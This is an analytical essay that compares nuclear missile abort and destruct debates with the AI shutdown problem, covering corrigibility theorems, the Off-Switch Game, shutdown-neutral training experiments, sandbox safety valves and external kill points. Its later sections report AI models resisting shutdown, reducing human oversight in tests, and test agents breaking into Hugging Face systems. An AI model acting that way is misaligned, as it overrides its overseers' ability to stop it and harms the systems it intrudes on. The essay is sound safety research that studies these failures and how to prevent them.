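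Other accounts disagree about how much the system could do by itself. RAND describes it as automated, allowing a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders. *the dead hand* (2009), a post on the writer Peter D. Smith's website, reports that declassified interviews with former Soviet officials suggested it might have been fully automatic. Some of those interviews also cast doubt on whether it was ever fully deployed.

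The best evidence on whether the Soviet command system was automatic is a 1985 Central Committee document, which Podvig discussed on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2006). Oleg Belyakov, who headed the committee's military industry department, complained in it that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. The leadership would have switched this system on in a crisis and told the adversary it had done so. Belyakov would hardly have complained if the existing system already worked that way, and Podvig concludes that the Soviet command system never operated in automatic mode.

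In 2006, Podvig also denied that Perimeter had any automatic response at all. In *Is the Dead Hand back?*, Podvig (2026) takes the more qualified position that the procedure had made an automatic mode possible in principle since the 1980s. He was responding to news reports in September 2026 that Russia had reactivated the Dead Hand. The reports were about a reserve command post deep inside a mountain, Kosvinsky Kamen. According to Podvig, Russia had recently completed a significant upgrade there but had never deactivated the command post. Victor Khalin, a retired general who took part in the upgrading, has written that the command post can work in automatic mode. His account is evidence of a capability, but nobody has shown that Russia uses it.

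Podvig doubts that automation would change much at this last step. An officer in a bunker who turns a key whenever a red light comes on adds little to what a circuit could do. Podvig sees more danger in automating the earlier step, when people assess a warning and decide whether to send the preliminary command. The Soviet missile forces' command centre once sent that command in error. Most missile divisions recognized the mistake, but one followed the procedures and raised its readiness.

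Perimeter may also have been meant to restrain Soviet leaders. Valery Yarynich said that a guaranteed ability to retaliate later would keep leaders from launching too early in a crisis, according to a Wired article quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. Yarynich's book on nuclear command is one of Podvig's main sources. His account fits the Soviet plan to absorb an attack before retaliating, although people who worked on such a system have an obvious reason to describe it favorably.

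Automatic launch can also make a threat more effective. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, asked more than 100 British members of parliament to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack if NATO intervened. They were nine percentage points more likely to support backing down when an automated system would carry out the threat, though on average they found the threat no more believable. A government that wants to frighten an opponent may therefore have a reason to give up its power to stop a launch.

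### Why SAC refused a self-destruct system

*Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) cites Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control* for SAC's reasons for leaving self-destruct systems off its armed missiles. SAC feared that the Soviets might find a way to detonate all the missiles in flight. General Thomas Power, an early head of SAC, warned that a recall or self-destruct mechanism would create a "fail-disable potential", meaning an enemy could use it to turn the missiles into duds.

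Every abort channel is also a target, because an abort has to stop a working missile even against the wishes of whoever launched it. An enemy who could send the command could therefore stop the missile too. The more missiles one channel can reach, the more useful it is to its owner and the more damage its misuse could do. Chip makers now raise much the same objection to kill switches in AI chips.

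A wrong stop on a test range destroys one rocket, but wrong stops across a whole missile force during a war could leave a country with much less to retaliate with. The abort channel could do harm even if nobody ever used it, because an enemy that merely believed it could disable the missiles that way might be more willing to attack.

SAC left the abort channel out of its missiles, so the enemy had no such channel to attack. But this also made every launch irreversible, including any the President had not ordered.

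### Frankel's case for destruction after launch

Sherman Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed instead in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990) that nuclear powers should be able to destroy their own missiles in flight after an accidental or unauthorized launch.

Looking back at the Cold War, Frankel thought an unauthorized launch might have been about as likely as an authorized one. Yet the United States had spent enormous sums on making authorized launches work and almost nothing on dealing with unauthorized ones. Frankel gives no figures for the likelihoods, so that comparison is a guess, but the complaint about spending does not depend on it.

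The United States and the Soviet Union had already covered such a launch in their 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. Each side must notify the other at once of an accidental or unauthorized incident that could lead to a nuclear detonation and create a risk of nuclear war. The side whose weapon is involved must also "immediately make every effort" to render it harmless or destroy it before it causes damage. Frankel found it remarkable that the United States signed this but never deployed any means of destroying a launched missile. Arms control officials' summaries of the agreement did not even mention the requirement to make the weapon harmless or destroy it.

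The agreement supports Frankel's argument less than it first appears to. A promise to make every effort in an emergency does not clearly require a government to build new equipment beforehand, and a government could say that it would do whatever it could with what it had. But the United States had no means of acting on a missile already in flight.

Frankel argued that an enemy would have a negligible chance of guessing the abort command during a missile's short flight. Espionage was the harder problem. If the government kept the commands in separate places, a single theft would not expose most of the force, but Frankel conceded that nothing could eliminate the risk. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, told him that a president would want to hear that there was no risk at all.

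Frankel answered that the owner could permanently switch off a missile's abort system after making an irrevocable decision to use the missile. The system would be active in peacetime and in a crisis, when the main worry was an unauthorized launch, but off in a deliberate war, when the main worry was that an enemy might misuse it. Frankel concluded that rejecting the idea on national security grounds had no scientific or logical basis.

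This answers much of SAC's objection, but the command that switches off the abort system needs protection too. If it failed to arrive during a war, the missiles would fly with their abort channel still open. If somebody misused it in peacetime, nobody could stop an unauthorized launch.

A government would also have to decide who could order an abort. Frankel reasoned that only the people entitled to order a launch could judge whether one was unauthorized, so the same people had to control the abort. If they delegated launch authority to lower commanders, they had to delegate abort authority as well. The abort could therefore undo a launch by a rogue crew, but it would not restrain a president who ordered a launch on a false warning, unless that president changed their mind.

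The target country would need to know what was happening, because if it saw a missile coming, it might fire back before the missile landed. Disarming the warhead in flight would be cheap, but the target country could not see that it had worked. Frankel therefore wanted the target country to be notified immediately and to be able to observe the missile's destruction.

### More time to decide, or a reason to gamble

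Frankel found retired submarine commanders "implacably opposed" to coded locks and very uneasy about destruction after launch, mainly because both might make the weapons more complicated and less reliable. When he made them choose between the two, they showed some preference for the destruct system, which, unlike the locks, would have left them free to fire.

The strongest disagreement was over *launch on warning*, which means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before any enemy warhead lands. Frankel estimated that an abort system would add about 20 minutes to the few a president now has to decide. Missiles would become a little more like bombers, because leaders could launch some and use the flight time to keep checking the warning.

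But the abort system would have to stay on during those 20 minutes. If the attack was real and the enemy had stolen the abort commands, it could use them against the missiles in flight. Frankel's safeguard against espionage is to switch the system off, which conflicts with leaving it on to gain time for decisions. The owner could shorten the exposure, but not remove it, by switching the system off once the attack was confirmed.

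Frankel also considered whether a president might "play chicken" by launching missiles as a threat, planning to destroy them before they arrived. He replied that the previous 40 years hardly suggested this was realistic. That answer is weak because no leader could have called a missile back during those years. SAC was able to keep bombers in the air for years only because they could return. Leaders who believed they could undo a launch might order one on weaker evidence, and then have to rely on the abort working every time.

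### Later proposals

Frankel cites an earlier discussion of the idea in a 1979 article by the physicist Richard Garwin. Later proposals came from a fairly small group. Sam Nunn, a former senator who had long worked on nuclear risks, called destruct packages on American and Russian missiles the shortest and cheapest route to missile defence, according to Aviation Week's *Cheap Missile Defense*. The comparison is fair for an accidental launch, though not for a deliberate attack, because a country can destroy its own missile more easily than someone else's.

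David Mosher and Lowell Schwartz of RAND then studied the idea in a report funded by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which Nunn co-founded. The Carnegie Endowment's *Beyond the Nuclear Shadow* (2003) describes a seminar on the findings. *Choices For U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (Mosher, 2004), a set of slides for a National Academy of Sciences committee, lists destruction after launch among ten options for reducing the risk of accidental or unauthorized use. RAND proposed beginning consultations about it early and deploying a system within five to seven years, alongside limited missile defences and taking some missiles off alert.

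Mosher distinguished three kinds of launch that such measures might address. A rogue commander or a terrorist could launch a missile without authority, a training accident or a malfunction could launch one by mistake, or leaders could launch one on purpose because they had been misinformed, for example by a faulty warning system. An abort is most promising against the first two, because the leaders never wanted the launch and only have to learn of it in time. After a false warning, the leaders have to discover within about 20 minutes that they were wrong, while the sensors or advisers that misled them may still be giving them false information.

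The RAND timetable passed without a deployment. In *Biden should do more to prevent the accidental launch of nuclear weapons*, Moniz and Nunn (2021) again suggested that a review of nuclear safeguards consider, as one option, destroying missiles after launch "for the first time". Ernest Moniz had been energy secretary under President Obama. The article also cites new cyber-threats to nuclear command and warning systems as a reason for the review, and those threats would also apply to an abort channel.

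Allen and Levin, a retired Marine general and the head of a technology company, argue that the technical objection is out of date. They say that engineers can now secure a one-way radio link far better than SAC could have, and that Sentinel, the planned replacement for the Minuteman III, should include a way to disarm a launched warhead. They may be right about the link, but attackers have also improved, and a secure link does not protect against an insider with legitimate access to it.

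Their main example is a false alarm in September 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be mistaken. They write that Petrov saved the world, but the episode supports their proposal less well than they suggest. Under the procedure Podvig describes, Soviet leaders would normally have waited for nuclear explosions before ordering a launch, so even a confirmed alarm might not have led to one.

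In 2024, according to Allen and Levin, it was still impossible to recall or deactivate a land-based, sea-based or cruise missile after launch.

### Two unknown probabilities

SAC's objection is sound only if the harm from enemy misuse of the abort channel outweighs the harm from the launches it would stop. Suppose that the chance of an unauthorized or mistaken launch is one in 10,000 per year and that an abort system would stop half of them. Suppose also that losing the missile force to enemy misuse would be ten times as bad as one such launch. The system would then be worth having if it added less than this to the yearly chance of losing the force:

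1/10,000 × 1/2 ÷ 10 = 1/200,000

These numbers are invented, and the answer depends almost entirely on them. If the chance of an unauthorized or mistaken launch were one in a million, the permitted risk of misuse would fall to one in 20 million, and few engineers would promise a risk that low for a radio link under attack by a hostile state.

Neither of the two probabilities is public. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* notes that quantitative performance data on American nuclear command and control remain classified. A former insider told Podvig that Soviet designers wanted an unauthorized launch to be about as improbable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Like the American one-in-a-million targets for warheads, that was a design goal, not a measurement. It also excludes launches that leaders might order because of a false warning.

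SAC probably overstated how attractive a stolen abort command would be. An enemy that relied on one would be staking its survival on a command it had never tried against a real attack, and some of the missiles might not respond. Using the command only to reduce the damage from a war already under way would be safer. But the enemy could gain from stopping only some of the missiles, and the owner might not learn of the theft until the missiles started to fail.

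Frankel showed that a government could limit the danger of misuse, but not that the remaining danger was smaller than the one he wanted to remove. SAC may well have been right to refuse, particularly in its early years, when it had less experience with secure radio links. But it apparently refused without calculating the risks, which is harder to defend. Frankel searched the archives of the Air Force and several defense contractors, and asked former officials, including former defense secretaries Robert McNamara and Harold Brown, but found no official study of whether the United States should be able to destroy its own missiles after launch.

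## Why an AI agent might resist shutdown, and designs meant to prevent it

The owner of a missile has to worry that an enemy will misuse its abort channel. The owner of an AI agent may also have to worry that the agent itself will resist shutdown, because an agent that pursues a goal usually achieves less of it once someone switches it off. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell's version of this point, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) explains that the incentive to stay on comes from pursuing a goal well and doesn't require a built-in survival instinct.

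Many AI systems pose no such problem. MuZero, a game-playing program from the company DeepMind, doesn't know that people could shut it down and couldn't prevent it if it did. Whether MuZero stops therefore depends only on people. Once an agent knows about its off switch and can interfere with it, the outcome also depends on what the agent wants. ("Want" and "prefer" describe here how an agent reliably behaves. They don't imply that it feels anything.)

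### What a stoppable agent has to do

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the problem its standard form. They called an AI system *corrigible* if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, and they set at least four conditions:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
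- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the fault.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it builds new systems or modifies itself.

Soares and colleagues studied shutdown separately because it is the crudest kind of correction. Their model agent has a shutdown button and a *utility function*, a rule that scores every outcome, and it picks the action with the highest expected score. The scores must make the agent shut down when someone presses the button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. They must also ensure that any agents it builds obey shutdown commands too. Within these limits, the agent should pursue its normal goal. The researchers did not expect anyone to attach such a button to a real agent, but they wanted a problem small enough to handle mathematically.

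An obvious design is to keep the normal score while the button is unpressed and to pay a fixed reward for shutting down after a press. The size of the reward turns out to be critical. Suppose the agent's work is worth 10 points if nobody interrupts it, and there is an even chance that somebody will press the button. By giving up one point's worth of work, the agent can either cut that chance to 10 percent or raise it to 90 percent. If shutting down pays nothing, the agent does better by preventing the press:

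leave the button alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

prevent the press: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1

If shutting down pays 20 points, the agent does better by causing the press:

leave the button alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15

cause the press: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9

An agent that is too eager to be shut down can be as dangerous as one that avoids shutdown. If it can't reach the shutdown button itself, it might deliberately cause harm so that its programmers press it.

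At a reward of exactly 10 points, the agent gains nothing from either kind of interference. But the value of the agent's real work changes over time, so the reward would have to change with it. Stuart Armstrong, one of the co-authors, proposed a correcting term that keeps the two equal. Thornley reports that Soares and colleagues found several ways in which an agent with such a term could still fail to be shutdownable.

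They were also sceptical of adding penalties for deceiving people or blocking the button. An agent that still stands to gain from deception has a reason to look for ways of influencing people that the penalty's definition does not cover. They compared such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They wanted an agent that never had the incentive, but none of the proposals they examined met all their conditions.

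### Thornley's theorem

Thornley's version of the shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The last requirement matters because a developer who can't get an agent that is both useful and stoppable may settle for a useful one that can't be stopped.

Thornley then proved three theorems about why this is hard. The first is, roughly, that an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to cause the press. The theorem is useful, even if its conclusion may seem obvious, because it lists the assumptions behind that conclusion. To be sure that an agent will leave the button alone, a designer has to make it violate at least one of them.

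In the theorem's setting, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent the press or try to cause it. Its choice affects only the probability of a press. The theorem assumes that:

- the agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available;
- the agent thinks at least one step ahead, and judges each action by what it expects to do or get next;
- the agent does not care in itself whether it has tampered with the button;
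- the agent doesn't mind if probability shifts between prospects that it ranks as equal;
- the agent's preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C;
- if the agent prefers one prospect to another, it prefers a higher chance of getting the better one.

An agent that thinks ahead treats each of its three options as a gamble between continuing to run and shutting down. It doesn't care about tampering in itself, so the gambles differ only in their odds. If it prefers to keep running, it prevents the shutdown button from being pressed, because that option gives it the best odds. Even a slight improvement in the odds is enough, since tampering carries no penalty in this setting.

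Most of these assumptions are hard to give up. An agent that couldn't think one step ahead, or that didn't care about its chances of success, would be of little use. The assumption about tampering looks more promising to drop, because developers could train an agent to avoid touching the button. Thornley doubts that they could rely on the result. They can reward good behaviour in the situations they think of, but they can't tell whether the agent has learned a general aversion to tampering or several narrow ones. Even a general aversion might be too weak if the agent later found an opportunity much more attractive than any it had seen in training.

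The first theorem applies only if the agent prefers one outcome to the other, so a designer might try to make it indifferent between them. The second theorem shows that an agent with *complete* preferences can be indifferent in only a few cases. Preferences are complete if, for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or ranks them exactly equal. Suppose an agent can discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long run, and for runs of the same length it prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent ranks a short run with three facts equal to a long run with two, it must prefer a long run with three facts to that short run. Each of the six short runs can therefore rank equal to at most one long run, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

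In reality, tampering would take time and effort. The third theorem shows that a patient agent will sometimes tamper anyway. Thornley's example is an agent patient enough to prefer 101 facts in the next period to 50 facts now. If the agent expects to be shut down before the next period, it would give up the 50 facts to prevent the shutdown. A more patient agent will sacrifice more, but an agent without patience can't do much useful work.

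### Deferring to a person who can make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for an agent that would accept shutdown because it treats shutdown as evidence of what a person wants. In their Off-Switch Game, a robot is considering an action but isn't sure whether a person would want it. The robot can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch the robot off. The robot's score equals the person's gain or loss.

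Suppose the action has an 80 percent chance of being worth 10 points to the person and a 20 percent chance of costing 20. If the robot switches itself off, it scores 0. If it acts at once, it can expect

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

If it defers to a person who never errs, the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so the robot can expect

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision at a rate *e*. Some of the errors are wrong stops, which lose the 10 points, and others are missed stops, which cost 20. Deferring is then worth

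0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e

This falls below 4 when *e* exceeds one third. If the person errs more often than that, the robot does better by ignoring them.

A robot that is certain the action is worth 10 points never gains by deferring. It gets 10 by acting and 10 × (1 − e) by deferring, where e is the chance that the person errs, so the two are equal only if the person never errs. Even for a robot that is only 99 percent sure the action is good, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so deferring is worse once the person errs more than about 2 percent of the time. As an agent learns more about what people want, a lower rate of human error is therefore enough to make deferring worse than acting.

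Within the game, the robot is right to bypass an unreliable person, because it does so for that person's benefit. The danger is that the robot may be confident and wrong. Soares and colleagues had already described an agent that is told to maximize people's internal satisfaction but isn't sure what satisfies them. It would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would resist anyone who wanted to stop it from drugging people. This agent is uncertain about the facts but not about its goal, which its programmers got wrong.

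A very uncertain robot has a strong incentive to ask, but it is too inefficient to be useful, according to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017). The off switch also works only if a person uses it. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) points out that people may find it hard to judge whether an AI should be off, and may leave it running because they want what it produces.

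### Training an agent not to care how long it runs

Thornley's preferred solution is to give up completeness. A complete agent with no preference between two options must rank them exactly equal, so a small bonus to either one would settle the choice. People often lack a preference without ranking the options equal. Someone who can't decide between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician will probably still be undecided if the law firm offers another hundred dollars. Thornley proposes training agents to lack preferences in this way between runs of different lengths, while keeping firm preferences between runs of the same length.

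Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a study that Thornley co-wrote, explain why this might help. Together with some other conditions, it implies that the agent takes the chances of a short or long run as fixed. Suppose an agent can collect 10 coins in a short run or 100 in a long one, and each is equally likely. By spending one coin to resist shutdown, it can raise the chance of the long run to 90 percent. An ordinary agent would pay, because its expected total rises from 55 coins to 90:

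0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 99 = 90

A neutral agent compares the results for each possible run length separately. Resisting shutdown would leave it with 9 coins instead of 10 if the run is short, and 99 instead of 100 if it is long. Because resisting leaves it worse off either way, the agent does not resist.

To train this attitude, Cullen and colleagues put agents in small grid worlds. An agent moves from square to square and collects coins until a set shutdown time, which it can delay by stepping on a button. It plays the same grid 32 times in a row, and its reward for each coin shrinks if it keeps choosing the same run length. It therefore gets the most reward by choosing short and long runs about equally often and collecting as much as it can in each.

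Cullen and colleagues scored agents on neutrality and usefulness. When there are two possible lengths, an agent scores 0 on neutrality if it always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. Usefulness is the number of coins the agent collects as a share of those available at the length it chose. In grids they had not seen in training, the new agents scored 0.75 or 0.77 on neutrality, depending on the learning algorithm, while conventionally trained agents scored 0. The new agents were also 11 or 18 percent more useful. This surprised the researchers, who suspect the random choices kept the agents from fitting too closely to the training grids.

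They trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, in a similar way and gave it 1,000 new multiple-choice problems. It took the best long option 436 times and the best short option 564 times, and never took a worse option of either length. A conventionally trained version chose the long option every time.

In a further test of 100 prompts, the model could gain expected reward by reducing human oversight. The conventionally trained version did so 91 percent of the time and the neutral version 47 percent. The drop is large, but 47 percent is close to the 50 percent expected from a coin toss, and the training had taught the model to choose at random between lengths. The result therefore doesn't show whether the model learned to leave its overseer alone or only became more random.

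A later version of the study, also called *Towards shutdownable agents*, provides better evidence. It tested two larger models on 500 prompts where influencing the time of shutdown meant giving something up. After training, the average probability that the model would do so fell from 62 to 30 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 42 to 23 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. If training had only made the choices more random, both figures would have moved toward 50 percent. Influencing shutdown was also almost never the trained models' most likely choice on a prompt. Still, a 23 percent chance of interference is far too high for a dependable shutdown mechanism, and the models were making written choices about hypothetical tasks.

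The design also has a gap in principle. A neutral agent won't sacrifice performance to avoid shutdown, but it may still avoid shutdown when that requires no sacrifice. In one set of control prompts, influencing shutdown also improved the score at every run length, and the neutral Qwen model tended to influence it. A real agent might likewise prolong its own run, or create other agents, as a side effect of doing its job well. In the discussion below the later version, one of the researchers concedes that neutrality alone would not prevent an agent from creating others if this helped at every run length, but adds that exact copies would be neutral too, and that the agent would not sacrifice performance to hide them.

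In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects that the usefulness score does not count what an agent loses by shutting down early, because it compares the agent only with others that run for the same length of time. In the example with 10 and 100 coins, an agent that can choose how long it runs, and picks each length half the time, gets a perfect score but collects 55 coins on average when it could have had 100. The larger the prize for running longer, the more it loses. Thorstad compares it to a tax dodger who reasons that paying is a waste of money whether or not he ends up in jail, and forgets that people go to jail for not paying.

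Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, which they plan to test. They cite Thornley's argument that neutral agents would act like agents that are certain they can't affect how long they run. Such an agent can still plan for a long run if one is likely. This is a good answer when people decide how long the agent runs, but less good when the agent has to keep itself running. A neutral robot would have no reason to spend time recharging its battery merely to run longer, so someone else would have to recharge it.

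### Giving the agent shutdown as its goal

A more radical idea is to give the agent the goal of being shut down. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) argue that this has three advantages. Shutdown is easier to define than most goals people might give an AI. An agent with access to its own off button would press it, and would have little reason to gather resources or improve itself first. The goal would work as a tripwire, because an agent that figured out how to escape human control would use that ability to shut itself down.

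This openly drops Thornley's requirement that the agent not cause its own shutdown. It also raises the question of why such an agent would do any work. Conitzer suggests making shutdown its primary goal and the task its secondary goal, with shutdown just beyond the agent's abilities, so that it would turn to the task instead. Alternatively, people could promise to shut it down in return for good work.

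Conitzer imagines the agent inside two nested sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments. The designers make the outer one as strong as they can. They make the inner one weak enough that any ability they would consider dangerous would also let the agent escape it. A simple, reliable shutdown button sits just outside the inner sandbox. Conitzer compares the arrangement to a safety valve that opens when the pressure gets too high.

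This design also resembles the weak link in a nuclear warhead, which must fail before the strong links do, because both depend on parts failing in the right order. Sandia's engineers could burn a weak link and measure when it failed, but nobody has a complete list of dangerous abilities or a way to measure when an agent acquires each one. Conitzer concedes that designers may misjudge the order in which these abilities appear. An agent might learn to manipulate people through its ordinary text messages before it learned to leave the inner sandbox.

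The main objection, which Soares and colleagues had raised in 2015, is that an agent whose goal is to be shut down might do harm to achieve it. Conitzer adds that the agent might first create other AI systems to make sure it stayed off, or delay its shutdown while it arranged the world to suit the plan. The wording of the goal also matters. If the goal is to press the button, the agent may find a way to press it without shutting down, and if the goal is to be off, it may find a destructive way to get there. Conitzer suggests combining the two, so that the goal is to press the button and thereby shut down.

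An agent may also fail to follow the goal its designers wrote. A language model's behaviour depends on its training as well as its instructions. If earlier training taught it to complete every objective, it might delay shutdown until it finished the secondary task, perhaps making major changes in the world along the way.

People could defeat the safety valve too. When an agent shuts itself down, its owner loses the valuable work it was doing and may restart it with a stronger inner sandbox. If the owner does this often enough, the agent may become dangerous before it can reach the button. An agent might also work well for so long that people come to depend on it completely, and then find a way to shut itself down, which for them would be a wrong stop on a very large scale.

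### Ranking obedience above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, keeps the task as a goal but puts it last. The agent has five goals in strict order:

1. defer to people;
2. keep the off switch working;
3. tell the truth;
4. avoid effects that are hard to reverse;
5. do the task.

Each goal has its own score, and the agent maximizes a weighted sum of the five. The weights are far enough apart that success on the task can't make up for disobedience. For example, if the task can change the total by at most 20 points and obedience changes it by 100, the agent always scores higher by obeying. This works only because the task score has a limit. Without one, a big enough success would outweigh any penalty.

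The agent gets the full score for deference only when it proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. It loses points for acting on its own or switching itself off unasked. So, unlike the robot in the Off-Switch Game, it waits even if it is certain it is right and even if the person often errs. Nayebi proves that for a single decision, with suitable weights, the agent's best strategy is always to wait, keep the switch working and tell the truth.

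This removes the main weakness of the Off-Switch Game, but somebody has to approve every action, and an agent may take thousands in a day. If the approvals become a formality, the agent will still be deferring to people who no longer really check what it does.

The guarantee is much weaker over many decisions. Nayebi proves an upper limit on the chance that the agent ever breaks the safety rules, provided that it has learned its goals and plans its actions with only small errors. As stated, however, the theorem requires each safety goal to win by a margin larger than any difference the later rounds could make. Let γ be the value the agent places now on one point of reward in the next round. The smallest margin is at most the weight of the fourth goal, and the later rounds could make a difference of more than eight times that weight, multiplied by γ/(1 − γ). The requirement therefore implies

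8γ/(1 − γ) < 1, so γ < 1/9

The theorem covers only agents that value the next round at less than a ninth of the present one. For these agents, the upper limit on the chance of a violation grows more than ninefold with each extra round, so it soon exceeds 100 percent unless the errors are extremely small. The theorem gives little assurance about an agent that works for hours, which needs the kind of patience that is a risk under Thornley's third theorem.

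Nayebi states that an obedient agent isn't necessarily beneficial. It may wait for approval and still do harm if the person approves a bad action, just as a missile crew may carry out a valid order based on a false warning. Nayebi can show that people benefit on balance only by assuming that they switch the agent off whenever its action looks worse than shutdown, and that shutdown does no harm on average.

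The design also has to survive tampering, since someone might alter the agent and remove its ranked goals. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can determine, for every altered agent, whether it will ever break the rules. Such a procedure could also determine whether any computer program will eventually stop, which mathematicians have long known to be impossible. Checking an agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps is feasible, however.

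Developers would still have to train the goals into the agent. Nayebi describes this as the ordinary machine-learning problem of gathering enough data and generalizing from it. He acknowledges that existing measures of honesty and impact work for chat-length interactions and would need further development for agents that run for hours. Calling the problem ordinary understates it, because the proofs assume that the learned goals are nearly correct in every possible situation, including those absent from training. Thornley's doubt about training an aversion to tampering was that nobody could confirm that what the agent learned would hold in all such situations.

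### How likely is resistance?

Thorstad accepts that the theorems follow from their assumptions but doubts that they show much about the risk to humanity. People who warn of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, have to answer the objection that someone could just switch the dangerous system off. Thorstad argues that the shutdown problem answers this objection only if agents would resist shutdown even when carrying on would lead to catastrophe, and that showing this takes further premises. Staying on may help an agent with one of its goals, but the agent may have others, such as respecting people's wishes. A catastrophe would also ruin many goals that have nothing to do with human welfare.

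Thorstad also thinks Thornley's theorem describes the wrong moment, because it concerns what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that prefers to eat something disgusting it has found on a walk, but drops it when its owner tells it to. A request changes the situation because it is evidence that something is wrong, as in the Off-Switch Game. An agent that cares about people's wishes would also see a difference between ignoring a request and tampering with a button that nobody had mentioned, which would violate the assumption that tampering doesn't matter in itself. Thornley argues that agents won't always do what people want. Thorstad replies that this is very different from causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning, just as a dog that sometimes disobeys its owner still won't eat them.

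Another theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, concerns situations an agent never met in training. They assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that would have produced the best performance there. In some new situations, most of those goals would lead it to avoid shutdown. Thorstad rejects the assumption because training also shapes behaviour in new situations. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake merely because it has never come across one.

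This last objection is convincing, since today's language models routinely handle requests unlike any in their training data. Thorstad is also right that none of the theorems shows that resistance is likely. But designers of a stop mechanism need to know whether they can rule resistance out. Sandia's engineers burned circuit boards because they could not show that their weapons were safe. Thornley's list of assumptions is similarly useful, because designers can use it to identify what they would have to change and then verify. Operators also need to stop agents that do much less than catastrophic harm, like those that broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

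Experimental evidence that AI agents resist shutdown is limited. In tests by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in 2025, some AI models kept working after being told they were about to be shut down. In a follow-up, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda found that clearer instructions stopped this behavior in the models they tested. Thorstad adds that the original study covered a single low-stakes task, and that most of the problematic behavior came from one of its thirteen models.

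The follow-up suggests that conflicting instructions explain these results better than any drive to survive. But a model that carries on because it misunderstood an order has still failed to stop, and people giving orders in an emergency may not phrase them carefully. An operator may have no time to find out whether an agent is confused or resisting, and so needs controls that work without its cooperation.

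## Stopping an AI agent from outside

An operator who cannot tell whether an agent is confused or resisting can still stop it by cutting off something it needs, such as the model, a password or electricity. Perez maps most of the places where people could intervene:

| Place | Who usually controls it | What can keep running after a stop there |
|---|---|---|
| Model service | The company that provides the model | The agent's program, and instructions the model has already issued |
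| User's account | The model or cloud company that issued it | Other users' agents, and the same user's agents at other companies |
| Credentials and tools | The business that deploys the agent, and the owners of the services it uses | The model and the program, which may turn to another tool |
| Server that runs the agent's program | The deploying business or its cloud provider | The model, for everyone else who uses it, and any copy of the program elsewhere |
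| Network connection | The operator of the server or network | The program itself, and tasks it has already scheduled on other systems |
| Chips | Their owner, and under some proposals a manufacturer or regulator | Copies of the agent on other chips |
| Power supply | The data centre or the electricity company | Copies of the agent at other sites |

Suspending accounts is already routine. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 controls on AI computing by readiness and places account suspension among those that companies can use now. But a suspended customer may move to another provider or split the work among several. Cloud companies also cannot stop an agent that runs on its owner's machines.

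Cutting the power is the crudest method. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that unplugging a data centre also stops any other important computing there, which is a reason to keep that computing in a separate building from the AI. Operators can instead unplug only certain chips or servers. Perez adds that a power cut may corrupt the logs that investigators need to reconstruct what the agent did.

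These stops do not reverse what the agent has already done elsewhere, such as sending a message. If several agents work together, people may also have to cut the communication channel between the agents.

A complete stop may therefore require several companies to act together. Perez compares this to the fight against Conficker, a computer worm that spread from November 2008. Antivirus companies, internet service providers and the registries that manage web addresses all had to help contain it. One participant later said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

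The target of a misbehaving agent can also defend itself. In July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face stopped an intrusion by OpenAI's test agents before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. This kind of defence doesn't need the cooperation of the agent's owner, but it protects only one target, and the agent can still try others.

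### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez also studied how often people stop AI systems that cause harm, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Perez started with about 1,400 incidents and excluded those in which AI was only incidental, which left 1,213. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these, or roughly 80 percent.

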